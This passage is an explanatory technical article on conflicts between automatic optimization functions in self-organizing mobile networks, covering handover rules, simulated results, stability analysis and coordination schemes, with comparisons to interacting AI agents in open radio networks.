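# Conflicts between self-organizing network functions, and what they teach about interacting AI agents

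## How a mobile network is run by many automatic optimizers

A self-organizing network (SON) is a mobile network that tunes many of its own radio settings through separate automatic control loops, called SON functions. Each function reads measurements and changes certain settings (its control parameters) to improve a measured quantity (its performance indicator), such as dropped connections or cell load. Because the functions work on the same cells and often on the same settings, a correction by one can disturb another. Engineers call this a conflict between SON functions. They have studied such conflicts since about 2010, first inside networks where one manufacturer wrote all the functions, later among control applications from competing vendors, and in 2026 among AI agents. An AI agent here is software built on a learned model that observes, decides and acts toward a goal without approval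 of each step.

### Cells and the handover rule

A mobile operator covers its territory with base stations, the masts and boxes that carry radio antennas. Each base station serves one or more cells. A cell is the area where phones connect through a particular antenna and frequency. Neighbouring cells overlap at their edges. When a phone leaves one cell during a call, it has to switch to the next without losing the connection. This switch is called a handover. The serving cell is the one that carries the connection, and the target is the one that may take it over.

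The network orders a handover based on signal measurements from the phone. The serving cell sends the phone a list of conditions, and the phone sends a report when its measurements meet one of them. The network may act on the report or ignore it. Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*, recorded 48,426 handovers on the three big US operators over more than 15,000 km of driving. One condition, which the standards call event A3, triggered 60 to 70% of them.

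Event A3 says that the target cell's signal plus an offset must exceed the serving cell's signal plus a hysteresis, and must go on doing so for a set time, the time-to-trigger. In symbols:

*T* + *O* > *S* + *H*, throughout the time-to-trigger

*T* and *S* are the strengths of the target and serving signals at the phone. The offset *O* favors the target if positive and disfavors it if negative, and the hysteresis *H* is a margin that stops phones from switching over trivial differences. All four are on the decibel scale, where 3 dB more means about twice the power. *Dynamic Modeling of Target Cell Location for Mobility Robustness Analysis* (Tokuyama, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which *O* is the target's individual offset minus both the serving cell's individual offset and a general offset. The hysteresis can range from 0 to 15 dB and the general offset from −15 to 15 dB. Fifteen decibels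 is a factor of about thirty in power, so these settings can move the switching point a long way.

Suppose a phone receives its serving cell at −100 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and a neighbour at −101 dBm, with a hysteresis *H* of 2 dB. Without an offset, the phone stays, because −101 is less than −98, the serving cell's level plus the hysteresis. With an offset *O* of 4 dB for the neighbour, the comparison becomes −97 against −98, and the phone moves to the weaker cell. The same rule then applies in reverse, with an offset *O′* for the old cell. If *O′* is 2 dB, the old cell counts as −98, which is greater than the new cell's −99 with hysteresis, and the phone goes back. Adding the two inequalities shows that a stationary phone can bounce like this only if *O* + *O′* is greater than 2*H*. Engineers call this a ping-pong handover.

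A bigger hysteresis or a longer time-to-trigger reduces the bouncing, but it also keeps the phone on a fading cell for longer, so the connection may fail before the handover is complete. Tokuyama derives the probabilities of both events and finds that the time-to-trigger that minimizes their sum depends on how densely the base stations are placed, so no single value suits a whole country. Operators also have no direct control over data speed, which their customers care about. Handover settings act on signal strength, and Ghoshal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between signal strength and data speed.

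### Four functions and what they change

A base station has hundreds of configuration parameters, and operators used to retune them periodically by hand. Fourth-generation mobile networks brought more and smaller cells, which made manual retuning impractical. The industry's standards added automatic functions for handover optimization and load balancing in Release 9, and for coverage optimization and energy saving in Release 10.

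Handover optimization tunes when phones switch cells. It uses the history of handovers, phones' reports and failure counts for each cell to adjust the offsets, hysteresis, time-to-trigger and related thresholds. *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2018), a requirements document from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, lists the failures this function should reduce. A handover can come too late, typically along motorways and railway lines, or too early, when a phone passes through an isolated patch of another cell's coverage and loses the new signal on leaving it. A phone can also switch to the wrong cell. The function should also cut unnecessary handovers, but this can conflict with reducing failures, so the operator sets the balance.

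Load balancing shifts users from crowded cells to emptier neighbours. In the version that Adamczyk and Kliks simulated in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023), it reads the share of each cell's resource blocks (the units of radio capacity that a base station hands out) that are in use, and changes the handover offset. The standard measures success by failure rates instead. ETSI's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2024), the European standards institute's edition of a companion specification, has the operator set maximum rates for connections that fail or break off because of load. It also gives load balancing a target for handover failures, which must be identical to the one for handover optimization, evidently because both functions change the same settings. Where two cells adjoin rather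 than cover the same area, load balancing can move only the phones in the strip where they overlap, which is also where handovers go wrong.

Coverage optimization adjusts the shape of cells by changing transmit power and the tilt and compass direction of antennas. It tries to cover an area well without giving up too much capacity. It uses phones' measurements, performance counts and alarms to find holes, where the signal is too weak to connect, and cells that reach far beyond their planned area. According to ETSI, a typical sign of a hole is a run of handover failures that handover optimization cannot fix, so both functions may detect a problem that only coverage optimization can solve.

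To reduce the electricity bill, the energy-saving function monitors traffic and switches off cells or carriers (the frequency bands on which a cell transmits), or reduces their capacity, when demand is low. Neighbouring cells may have to extend their coverage to fill the gap, and the equipment has to be switched back on when traffic returns.

The standard specifies each function's inputs, settings and targets but leaves the algorithms to manufacturers. The ETSI specification places load-balancing decisions in the base station, handover-optimization decisions in either the base station or the management system above it, and coverage-optimization decisions in the management system.

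### One cycle for every function

3GPP describes the same procedure for all self-optimization:

1. The function monitors its input data.
2. When the data miss the operator's targets, this triggers the optimization algorithm.
3. The function carries out corrective actions.
4. It evaluates the result. If the state of the system is unsatisfactory, it may have to fall back, that is, restore the configuration from before the correction.
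5. It returns to monitoring.

This cycle is sound for a function working alone, but its fourth step is weak when other functions are running too. 3GPP requires each function to have at least one indicator of its own so that the operator can compare performance before and after. The cycle doesn't require a function to check other functions' indicators, and it doesn't separate the effect of the function's own correction from that of a change another function made in the same minutes.

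The document treats this case separately, under the name "SON functions in conflict". Several functions try to change the same or associated parameters, and one or more may miss its target because "they may have conflicting demands on network resources". Associated parameters include the power, tilt and direction of one cell's antenna, as well as the parameters of neighbouring cells. A change can also conflict with an earlier one that is still having effects. Commands that merely differ don't conflict unless they threaten a target. This is sensible, but an operator with vague targets will have trouble saying whether a conflict exists.

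### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Later work sorts conflicts by how the two functions are linked. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, uses three types for every generation of the technology.

In a direct conflict, two functions try to set the same control parameter to different values. Load balancing raises the offset toward a less crowded neighbouring cell, so that phones leave a crowded cell sooner. Handover optimization lowers the same offset, because phones that leave too soon lose their connections. (Wadud and colleagues describe this example with the signs reversed, treating the offset as a margin that holds phones back. Both conventions are common, so a reader comparing papers should check which one is in use.) The offset can have only one value, so the later command replaces the earlier one.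 The improvement that the first function computed never happens, and the function sends its command again in the next cycle.

An indirect conflict involves different parameters that are known to affect the same behaviour of the network. Adamczyk and Kliks give the example of one application that changes a handover offset while another changes an antenna's tilt. The tilt alters how far the signal reaches and the offset alters where phones switch, so both move the effective boundary of the cell. In their own simulation, load balancing changes only the offset, and handover optimization changes only the hysteresis and the time-to-trigger. The two functions share no settings, but they still conflict because load balancing can raise *O* while handover optimization lowers *H*, until *O* + *O′* exceeds 2*H* and the bouncing condition above is met.

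In an implicit conflict, one function harms another's indicator through a link nobody had recorded, so the conflict can be detected only from the damage it causes. For example, an energy-saving function switches off a carrier, which leaves the cell with fewer resource blocks and increases congestion. Data speeds then fall, even though the application responsible for service quality has changed nothing and no other function has changed its parameters.

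The example counts as implicit because the records omit the link, even though it is well known that a cell with fewer carriers has less capacity. If an operator recorded the link, the conflict would become indirect without any change to the network. The line between the second type and the third therefore depends as much on what has been recorded as on physics. The distinction still matters in practice because software can check a recorded link before an action takes effect, while the effects of an unrecorded link appear afterwards, mixed with ordinary changes in traffic and radio conditions.

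Some documents on open networks add a temporal conflict, in which a function acts before the network has settled after the previous change. Wadud and colleagues treat timing as a circumstance that can accompany any of the three types. This seems right, since bad timing can cause a conflict only through some link between the functions.

### From one vendor's functions to many vendors' applications

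The first SON functions followed written rules that somebody could usually read. Centralized SON systems often came from third parties, because they had to work across equipment from several manufacturers, but in the usual account a single vendor supplied all the functions. Such a vendor could list every interaction and settle many conflicts during design. Where this wasn't enough, the network could have a coordinator, a component above the loops that allows, delays, changes or refuses their actions.

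Learning functions, known as cognitive autonomous networks, came next. They replace the rules with policies learned from data. Two recent papers apply this approach to handover settings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) learns the settings for a single pair of cells from recorded data instead of live trials. *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (2026) uses several learners to tune the offsets between cells. An offset may then change while a phone's time-to-trigger is still running, so the paper's version of the rule tests each measurement against the offset in force at that instant.

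According to Wadud and colleagues, learning makes conflicts harder to handle in two ways. First, a function now learns the link between its parameters and its indicator, so engineers cannot catalogue the conflicts at design time. Second, functions that train separately can learn policies that make sense individually but work badly together.

Open radio networks let an operator buy each optimizing application from a different company. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, specifies a base station in three parts with open interfaces between them: a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit that schedules traffic, and a central unit for higher functions such as mobility. Two kinds of controller above these units run third-party software. The faster controller hosts xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and send commands straight to the radio equipment. The slower one hosts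 rApps, which take more than a second to act and set policies and configurations. A third kind of application, still emerging, runs inside the base station's units and is faster than either. Wadud and colleagues cite industry analysts who count more than 50 vendors building xApps and rApps.

Applications in different layers can conflict. An xApp can act against an rApp's policy many times before the rApp next updates that policy. Controllers in different regions can also conflict where their cells adjoin, and the survey found no O-RAN specification that covers these conflicts.

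The table condenses the survey's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | SON functions | Learning functions | Open networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each function, or one coordinator | A central controller | Fast and slow controllers, each with its own applications |
| How functions decide | Written rules | Learned policies | Learned policies that differ from vendor to vendor |
| Who builds them | One vendor | One vendor | Many vendors |
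| Who can see inside | The vendor | The vendor, though the learned logic is opaque | No single party; the applications are black boxes to the operator and to each other |
| Who can enforce a decision | The vendor, through the design | The vendor, through the central controller | Only a component that intercepts commands at the interfaces |

These entries are judgements about architecture, and nobody has measured them. The middle column is the least settled. In one comparison, Wadud and colleagues rate the enforceability of decisions among learning functions as high, because a single company builds everything. In another, which combines enforcement with visibility, they rate it as moderate. Both ratings can be right, because a company may have full power to block an action but little idea whether it should.

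The structure of the conflicts has stayed the same. Today's two xApps conflict over the same offset as the two functions did in the 2010s, for the same reasons, and the three types of conflict describe both cases. An engineer's knowledge of how tilt, power and offsets interact still applies, but the engineer can no longer open the functions and no longer has the authority to rewrite them.

### Why engineers now compare these loops with AI agents

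An operator of an open network runs optimizers from different makers. Each has its own goal, some learn as they run, and they interact only through the shared network. People expect something similar when many AI agents work in one environment. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, call the applications agents. They point out that such an agent may keep an internal memory and change its behaviour as conditions change, and that the open architecture gives independently deployed applications no way to learn each other's objectives. They argue that one cannot predict the conflicts by studying each agent in isolation.

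Natanzi and Tang's own two test agents, one protecting a limit on delay and the other saving energy, followed simple fixed rules. They chose such rules deliberately, so that any trouble could be attributed to the interaction rather than to a clever or faulty learner. This makes the comparison with AI agents more interesting in one respect, because trouble that simple controllers can produce doesn't require sophisticated agents. However, the test doesn't show how agents that learn would behave in the same position.

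AI agents have meanwhile entered the network one level above the optimizers. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) proposes three cooperating agents that interpret the intents of operators and applications and choose which rApps to activate and with what parameters. The agents test the chosen rApps on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network), then deploy and monitor them. Wadud and colleagues conclude from reported response times that reasoning by language models belongs in the slower tier, away from time-critical control.

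The comparison is limited because a network function adjusts a short list of settings, while an AI agent that writes code, sends messages or spends money has no such list. A handover offset, for example, is a number with a known range, and a command to change it passes through an interface where other software can inspect it.

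## How two sound optimizers harm each other

Load balancing and handover optimization both adjust the rule that decides when a phone changes cells. Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues (2011) ran the two functions together in a simulated LTE (fourth-generation mobile) network and measured the effect on each function's indicators in *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks*. Each function had already improved a simulated network when it ran alone, so any new problems had to come from combining them.

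### A moving crowd in 36 cells

The simulated network had 36 cells of irregular size and shape. Each contained 14 background users, 504 in all. Another 50 users formed a dense crowd that crossed the network on a fixed path. All users moved at 30 km/h and needed a constant 256 kbit/s. During the 20-minute run, the crowd overloaded cells along its way.

Load balancing acted every second. Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues had described the algorithm in *Load Balancing in Downlink LTE Self-Optimizing Networks* (2010). It starts from a cell's "virtual load", the number of resource blocks that all its users need divided by the number it has. A cell with *M* users and a virtual load *ρ* above 1 has *M*(1 − 1/*ρ*) unsatisfied users, or 10 out of 30 at a virtual load of 1.5. The algorithm raises the offset toward neighbouring cells in small steps. At each step it estimates how many blocks the departing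 phones would need in their new cell, and it adopts the offset only if that cell stays below its own load limit. It stops when the crowded cell's load is acceptable or the offset reaches its maximum. In the 2010 simulations, with an irregular layout and a crowd of 40, this cut the average number of unsatisfied users from 9.8 to 4.5.

Handover optimization acted every 60 seconds, with an algorithm from Jansen, Balan and colleagues, in *Weighted performance based handover parameter optimization in LTE*. For each cell it computes a score, in which lower is better:

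score = handover failures + 0.5 × ping-pongs + 2 × link failures

Handover failures and ping-pongs are percentages of all handovers, and link failures are a percentage of active calls. The algorithm picks from a list of allowed pairs of hysteresis and time-to-trigger, ordered by how readily they trigger a handover, from most to least. At each interval it moves along the list, reversing direction if the score has become worse since the last move. In Jansen and colleagues' own simulation, this crude search reduced link failures and handover failures but increased ping-pongs, which have the lowest weight in the score. It took about 400 seconds to do so because it had started in the wrong direction.

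Such a search is weak because it treats every change in the score as the result of its own last move. Jansen and colleagues kept the measuring window shorter than the interval between moves so that the function's earlier settings would not distort the score. This precaution doesn't help against a load balancer that may change the offsets 60 times within the same minute.

### How a higher hysteresis cancels the offset

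The handover rule *T* + *O* > *S* + *H* can be rearranged as *T* − *S* > *H* − *O*. Load balancing changes *O* and handover optimization changes *H*, but only the difference, the threshold *H* − *O*, matters to the phone. With made-up but realistic values, the conflict runs as follows:

1. The hysteresis is 3 dB and the offset is 0. Phones leave the cell when the neighbour is more than 3 dB stronger.
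2. The crowd arrives, and load balancing raises the offset to 5 dB. The threshold falls to −2 dB, so phones now leave even if the neighbour is slightly weaker.
3. Those phones have a weaker signal than before, and the strong cell they just left now interferes with it. Some links fail and some phones bounce back. The handover score gets worse, and over several intervals handover optimization raises the hysteresis to 6 dB.
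4. The threshold is now 1 dB. Of the 5 dB that load balancing added, 3 have gone, and phones that had bounced back are stuck in the crowded cell.

Handover optimization can also help load balancing. If it happens to lower the hysteresis, phones can leave the crowded cell more easily.

The handover condition printed in the paper has the serving and target cells the wrong way round, so it would send phones from strong cells to weak ones. Jansen and colleagues state the condition correctly, as does the standard's text reproduced in Long Term Evolution's *LTE RRC Event A3* (2011).

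Lobinger and colleagues followed the process in one cell near the crowd's path that took in phones from overloaded neighbours. Without load balancing, this cell had a spell of ping-pongs at about 370 seconds, and handover optimization removed them within two intervals. With load balancing on, link failures triggered the handover optimizer much earlier, and it never got the problems under control. It was still changing the hysteresis at the end of the run, long after the crowd had moved on. Lobinger and colleagues don't explain why the damage outlasted its cause. A likely reason is that the optimizer's search recovers slowly from a bad setting, because it stores only its previous score and can move only one step a minute.

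### What happened across the network

The table gives the paper's network-wide averages over 20 minutes. The last column applies the paper's weights to the three handover indicators.

| Functions running | Unsatisfied users | Ping-pongs (%) | Handover failures (%) | Link failures (%) | Handover score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| Handover optimization | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 12.7 |
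| Load balancing | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 37.4 |
| Both, uncoordinated | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10 (probably 1.0) | 9.6 | 31.0 as printed, 22.0 with 1.0 |
| Both, with coordinator | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 15.4 |

The handover-failure figure of 10 for the uncoordinated pair looks like a misprint. According to the paper's text, the pair's score was about 15% higher than with neither function. A value of 10 would make it 61% higher, while 1.0 makes it 14% higher. The paper also plots the handover-failure ratio over time, on a scale that ends at 4%. The rest of this section therefore uses 1.0 and a score of 22.0.

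Load balancing alone cut the number of unsatisfied users by 78%, but it harmed handovers and almost doubled link failures. When both functions ran, the handover score (lower is better) was 22.0, compared with 12.7 for handover optimization alone and 19.3 with no optimization. An operator who switched on both functions would therefore have had more dropped connections than with neither.

The harm was uneven, though. The uncoordinated pair had the fewest unsatisfied users of all five settings, so on average handover optimization didn't hurt load balancing, even though a higher hysteresis works directly against it. The difference in speed probably explains this. Load balancing can reset an offset every second, anywhere between 0 and 10 dB, so it can make up for a higher hysteresis long before handover optimization acts again. Handover optimization was still useful, since load balancing without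 it had a score of 37.4.

The count of unsatisfied users depends only on load, so it leaves out users whose links have just failed, which makes load balancing look better than it is. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 unsatisfied users could easily be chance. The gap between scores of 12.7 and 22.0 is less likely to be chance, because it is much larger and has a clear mechanism.

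### A coordinator with three rules

Lobinger and colleagues considered merging the two algorithms into a single function that could settle the conflict internally. They rejected this because a merged function becomes unwieldy as more algorithms join it, and because improving one part would be harder. They left both algorithms unchanged and put a coordinator above them, with three rules:

- COO1 checks whether a cell's handover indicators have become much worse since the last observation period. If they have, it reduces the cell's offsets, for example by 2 dB, or switches load balancing off for a while.
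- COO2 applies when load balancing was active for more than a set share of the last period, such as 10%. Handover optimization may then not raise the hysteresis in the overloaded cell, which would keep phones in, or lower it in the receiving cells, which would send them back.
- COO3 compares short-term indicators with their long-term average. After an unusual jump, it cancels all offset changes and switches load balancing off for the next few periods.

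COO3 has to assume which function caused the jump. It picks load balancing because that function acts far more often and makes bigger changes. This guess is reasonable with two functions but would be poor with ten.

Under the coordinator, link failures fell from 9.6% to 6.0% and the handover score from 22.0 to 15.4, but unsatisfied users doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 and ping-pongs rose from 3.5% to 4.7%. If the handover-failure figure is a misprint, link failures are the only one of the four indicators that improved. The rules COO1 and COO3 both work by cutting back load balancing, so one would expect these increases. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how an operator values a dropped call against a slow connection, and the paper's weights don't cover that choice.

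Lobinger and colleagues describe the coordinated network as equal to the individual algorithms and locally better. The 20-minute averages don't quite support this, because each function did better at its own task when it ran alone. Lobinger's team notes that after about 400 seconds the coordinated network came close to the stand-alone results on everything except ping-pongs, so part of the gap comes from the start of the run. They give no results for the rules one at a time, so it is unclear whether all three are needed.

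### Why loops that are stable alone can be unstable together

One simulated pair cannot show when such trouble should be expected. Combes, Altman and Altman (2012), in *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks*, took a more general approach. They left out the details of particular functions and treated each as a loop that moves one parameter at a speed set by one indicator:

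rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the loop's own parameter. For a function that holds an indicator at a target, *F*ᵢ is the gap between the indicator and the target. A loop is stable if it returns to its resting point after a disturbance. When a loop runs alone, with all the other parameters fixed, it is stable provided that its indicator falls steadily as its parameter rises. Designers normally test this case. When all loops run at once, each gap depends on every parameter, so the test no longer determines whether the loops are stable.

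Close to a joint resting point, where every loop meets its target, straight lines can stand in for the curves. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the distances of two parameters from that point. Then:

rate of change of *e*₁ = *a* *e*₁ + *b* *e*₂

rate of change of *e*₂ = *c* *e*₁ + *d* *e*₂

The four numbers form a matrix *A* with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*). The numbers *a* and *d* describe how each loop corrects itself, while *b* and *c* describe how each disturbs the other. Each loop is stable alone if *a* and *d* are negative, but the two are stable together only if both eigenvalues of *A* have negative real parts. An eigenvalue is the growth rate of a mixture of errors that keeps its proportions as it grows or shrinks. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part is the growth rate, and the errors also oscillate.

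Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, turn this into a test for two loops: *ad* − *bc* must be positive and *a* + *d* must be negative. Two loops that are stable alone always meet the second condition, so only *ad* > *bc* remains to check, meaning that the product of the self-corrections must exceed the product of the cross-effects. If *b* and *c* have opposite signs, their product is negative and the pair always passes. The pair can become unstable when the cross-effects have the same sign and are strong.

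The papers also use an equivalent condition that is more convenient for large systems. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Stable linear loops always have one of the form *V* = *e*ᵀ*Xe*, where *e* is the list of errors and *X* is a symmetric matrix that makes *V* positive for every nonzero *e*. *V* always falls if *A*ᵀ*X* + *XA* is negative definite, meaning that *e*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ*X* + *XA*)*e* is negative for every nonzero *e*. Standard software can search for a suitable *X* even when there are many loops.

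### Two pairs worked through

The first example, an escalating pair, has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1). Each loop alone removes 95% of an error within three units of time. But *ad* is 1 and *bc* is 4, so the pair fails the test. Errors that are equal and opposite die out quickly (eigenvalue −3), but errors that are equal grow (eigenvalue 1). If both errors are 1, each loop's own correction pulls its error down at a rate of 1 while the other loop pushes it up at a rate of 2. Even an error that starts in one loop spreads to the other, and after three units of time both errors are about 10 times the size of the original.

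Changing one sign makes the rows (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). The cross-effects are as strong as before, but *bc* is now −4 and the pair passes the test. The eigenvalues are −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i, so the errors circle the resting point as they shrink. The sum of their squares is a Lyapunov function that falls continuously, so this spiralling pair always settles in continuous time.

Real functions act at intervals. Suppose both loops act at the same moment, and each moves by the rate above times a step size *h*. In the spiralling pair, each round then multiplies the size of the error by √((1 − *h*)² + 4*h*²), so the error shrinks only if *h* is below 0.4. A loop that runs alone multiplies its error by 1 − *h* each round.

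| Step size *h* | Error left after one step, alone | Error left after one step, spiralling pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, *h* = 1. This is the best setting for each loop alone, because it removes the loop's whole error in one step, so an engineer who tuned each function separately for speed would choose it. Together, however, the two loops double the error at every step. An error of 1 in the first loop becomes −2 in the second, then −4 in the first, then 8 in the second. The best common step size for the pair is 0.2, and even then it takes about ten rounds to reduce an error to a third.

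The limit is much looser for a single loop. *Closed-Loop L4S-as-a-Service in 5G-Advanced* (2026) presents a loop that limits delay by controlling how much traffic the network admits. The paper gives the stability condition as |1 − *KG*| < 1, where *K* is how strongly the loop reacts and *G* is how strongly the loop's parameter affects the indicator. If *G* is 1, the loop is stable for any *K* below 2, five times the limit for the spiralling pair. *G* changes with traffic, so the design doesn't rely on this condition alone. The loop also waits for three bad measurements in a row before taking stronger action, and it limits the size and frequency of its changes.

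A common remedy is to run one function much more slowly than the other, which stops the error from growing in the spiralling pair but not in the escalating pair. If the first loop of the spiralling pair keeps *h* = 1 and the second drops to 0.1, the error is multiplied by about 0.63 per round in the long run, where before it doubled. In the escalating pair, the same change only slows the growth to about 23% per round. Slowing one loop multiplies *ad* and *bc* by the same positive number, so a pair that fails the test *ad* > *bc* fails it at any speed.

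### Instability in models of real networks

Combes and colleagues give an example with one base station and two functions. One function adds radio resources when too many users get less than 2 Mbit/s. The other admits more users when file transfers are faster than their target. Extra resources speed up the transfers, so the second function lets in more users. More users mean more slow connections, so the first function adds resources again. This escalation can also run in reverse, toward fewer users and fewer resources. The model is unstable for a large set of target combinations, even though the arriving traffic is only a third of the station's full capacity.

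Their other example shows that loops with the same goal can destabilize each other. Twelve base stations on a regular grid all run the same function, which adjusts a station's transmit power so that 80% of the users in neighbouring cells get an adequate data rate. The point where every station meets this target is unstable, so small deviations from it grow. To check that the regular grid wasn't causing the instability, they also placed stations at random, with 100 layouts for each density. The share of unstable networks rose quickly toward 1 as the stations got closer together, presumably because each then affects its neighbours more strongly. This matters for operators because they add stations where traffic is heaviest.

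Tall and colleagues simulated three functions in each of seven base stations, 21 loops in all. One function balanced load by changing the power of the pilot signal (the reference signal phones use to choose a cell), another set the admission limit, and the third set the power for data. The matrix had already shown that the system was unstable, and the simulation confirmed it. Load balancing shrank the busiest cell, but nothing lowered that cell's data power to match. Its signal interfered with neighbouring cells, which had just expanded to take its users, and service in those cells got much worse.

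All these results come from models. Wadud and colleagues find that research on conflicts between SON functions in general relies mainly on simulation, so researchers know more about how instability can arise than about how often it does in working networks.

### The coordination matrix

Combes and colleagues stabilize the loops by giving each one a weighted mixture of several loops' gaps instead of only its own. The weights form a coordination matrix *C*, so the errors follow *CA* instead of *A*. They choose *C* so that all the eigenvalues of *CA* have negative real parts.

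In principle the best choice is *C* = −*A*⁻¹, which makes every error die out at the same rate without disturbing the others, but it may require every loop to receive data from every other. (The 2012 paper omits the minus sign that the 2013 paper includes. Without it, every error would grow.) A more practical choice is *C* = −*A*ᵀ*W*, where *W* holds a weight for each function. It moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the weighted sum of squared gaps fastest, and each loop needs data only from the loops whose indicators its own parameter affects. With equal weights, the escalating pair's eigenvalues change from 1 and −3 to −1 and −9, and the pair settles.

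Tall and colleagues prove that two loops can always be stabilized without exchanging any data, by rescaling their reactions. The paper doesn't discuss that this can make one of the loops unstable on its own. If a pair fails the test *ad* > *bc*, positive scaling factors cannot stabilize it, so one of the two factors has to be negative. For the escalating pair, the paper's formula leaves the first loop unchanged and runs the second backwards at half strength. The pair then settles, but the second loop, which used to be stable alone, now needs the first to keep it stable. If the first function ever stops, for example for maintenance, the second drives its parameter away from the target.

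For larger systems, Tall and colleagues use the matrix *C* closest to −*A*⁻¹ that guarantees stability and has zeros wherever two stations have no data link. A central server computes *C* in advance and sends each loop its row. With such a matrix, the 21 loops became stable and the loads evened out in less than ten minutes.

The method requires more of the functions than the 2011 rules did. Somebody has to estimate *A*, for instance by raising and lowering each parameter slightly and recording every indicator. The estimates depend on traffic, so both papers suggest keeping a separate set for each hour of the day. The functions also have to accept one another's indicators as inputs, which is hard to arrange when they come from different vendors.

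### What linearity assumes away

The straight-line model is reliable only near the joint resting point. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that if the model is stable there, the real system is also stable in some neighbourhood of that point, but it doesn't give the neighbourhood's size. Load balancing in the 2011 simulation moved offsets by as much as 10 dB, a factor of ten in power, and the straight-line model can't be assumed to hold over such a range.

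The model also leaves out most forms of lasting oscillation. In a linear model, errors normally either die out or grow forever, while real settings have limits and may swing between them indefinitely. *Guaranteeing and Explaining Stability across Heterogeneous Load Balancing using Calculus Network Dynamics* (2025) reports that a load-balancing algorithm evened out the loads of base stations but often kept oscillating. The paper traces this to transfers that don't conserve load. A phone at the edge of a cell may need more resource blocks in its new cell than it freed in the old one, so each correction creates a new imbalance. The paper derives a bound on the size of these swings, which operators may find more useful than a yes-or-no answer about stability.

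A less obvious assumption is that the targets are compatible. Both theory papers require *A* to be invertible, which guarantees exactly one point where every loop meets its target. Load balancing and handover optimization may have no such point. Suppose, as a simplification, that both act only on the handover threshold *H* − *O*, that load balancing steers it toward −2 dB and handover optimization toward 3 dB, and that load balancing corrects 60 times as fast. The threshold then settles at about −1.9 dB, very close to load balancing's target, but *O* and *H* keep rising together until one of them reaches its limit. This is only a sketch, because the real handover optimizer searches for a good score rather than steering toward a fixed threshold. It does fit the simulation's lopsided results, in which the faster function achieved its goal and the slower one kept adjusting.

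Tall and colleagues' 21-loop simulation supports the same conclusion. In a linear system with an invertible matrix, the weights in *C* affect how the loops reach their targets but not whether they do. In the simulation, the weights did change the outcome. With equal weights, the loads evened out but some stations missed their coverage targets. With 20 times the weight on coverage, the stations came closer to those targets but the loads were no longer balanced. Probably no setting could meet all the targets, and in that case coordination means choosing which loops miss theirs and by how much.

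*Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) drops the assumption that a loop reacts to every deviation. It models each agent as a controller that checks its indicators at intervals and acts only when one leaves an acceptable range. According to Wadud and colleagues, the paper concludes that two such agents can share a parameter without arbitration if their acceptable ranges overlap, although it doesn't establish this for learned policies. In the sketch above, a tolerance of 3 dB on each side would be enough to end the climb.

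The differential equations also leave out delay, since each loop responds to the state of the network at that instant. A loop that works from older data keeps correcting after it has done enough, which is how Natanzi and Tang explain the oscillation between their two agents. Combes and colleagues allow for noisy measurements and separate steps, but their result holds as the steps become very small, and the spiralling pair shows how much can go wrong when they are larger. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) adds that functions in an open network run on several time scales, observe only part of its state, and adapt while the others are adapting. It therefore treats formal guarantees as hard to obtain there and turns to cruder protections, such as limits on how fast, how far and how widely a function may change the network.

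## Finding out before deployment which optimizers will conflict

Before an operator can test whether two loops are stable together, someone has to notice that they affect each other. This gets harder as networks become more open. Wadud and colleagues cite controllers already sized for "potentially hundreds of xApps", and even ten applications can run in 1,013 different combinations of two or more. The usual procedure therefore starts with the steps that take the least effort. The operator lists the loops and maps their links on paper, then measures how the linked loops behave, and finally decides whether the overlap does any harm.

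### Listing every loop

*Knowledge Modeling for Conflict Detection in Self-organized Networks* (Räisänen and Tang, 2012) describes each running function by its type, its location and three scopes. The input scope is the area from which the function collects data. The impact area is the area its actions affect, anywhere from one cell to the whole network. The impact time is how long an action affects other functions, which can be much longer than the interval between actions.

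In an open network, the developer has to supply much of this information. In *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), each application comes with a manifest that lists its inputs and outputs, the parameters it controls and the indicators it needs. A function's scopes are known only once it is running somewhere.

The table lists the four functions from the earlier sections. Energy saving here also lowers transmit power, as it does in the conflict that Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) study in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*. The intervals for load balancing and handover optimization come from the 2011 simulation by Lobinger and colleagues, and the other two intervals are assumptions.

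| Function | Writes | Reads | Affects | Acts every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Handover offset | Cell load | Cell and neighbours | Second |
| Handover optimization | Offset, hysteresis, time-to-trigger | Handover failures, link failures, ping-pongs | Cell and neighbours | Minute |
| Coverage optimization | Transmit power, antenna tilt | Phones' measurements, handover failures | Cell and neighbours | Few hours |
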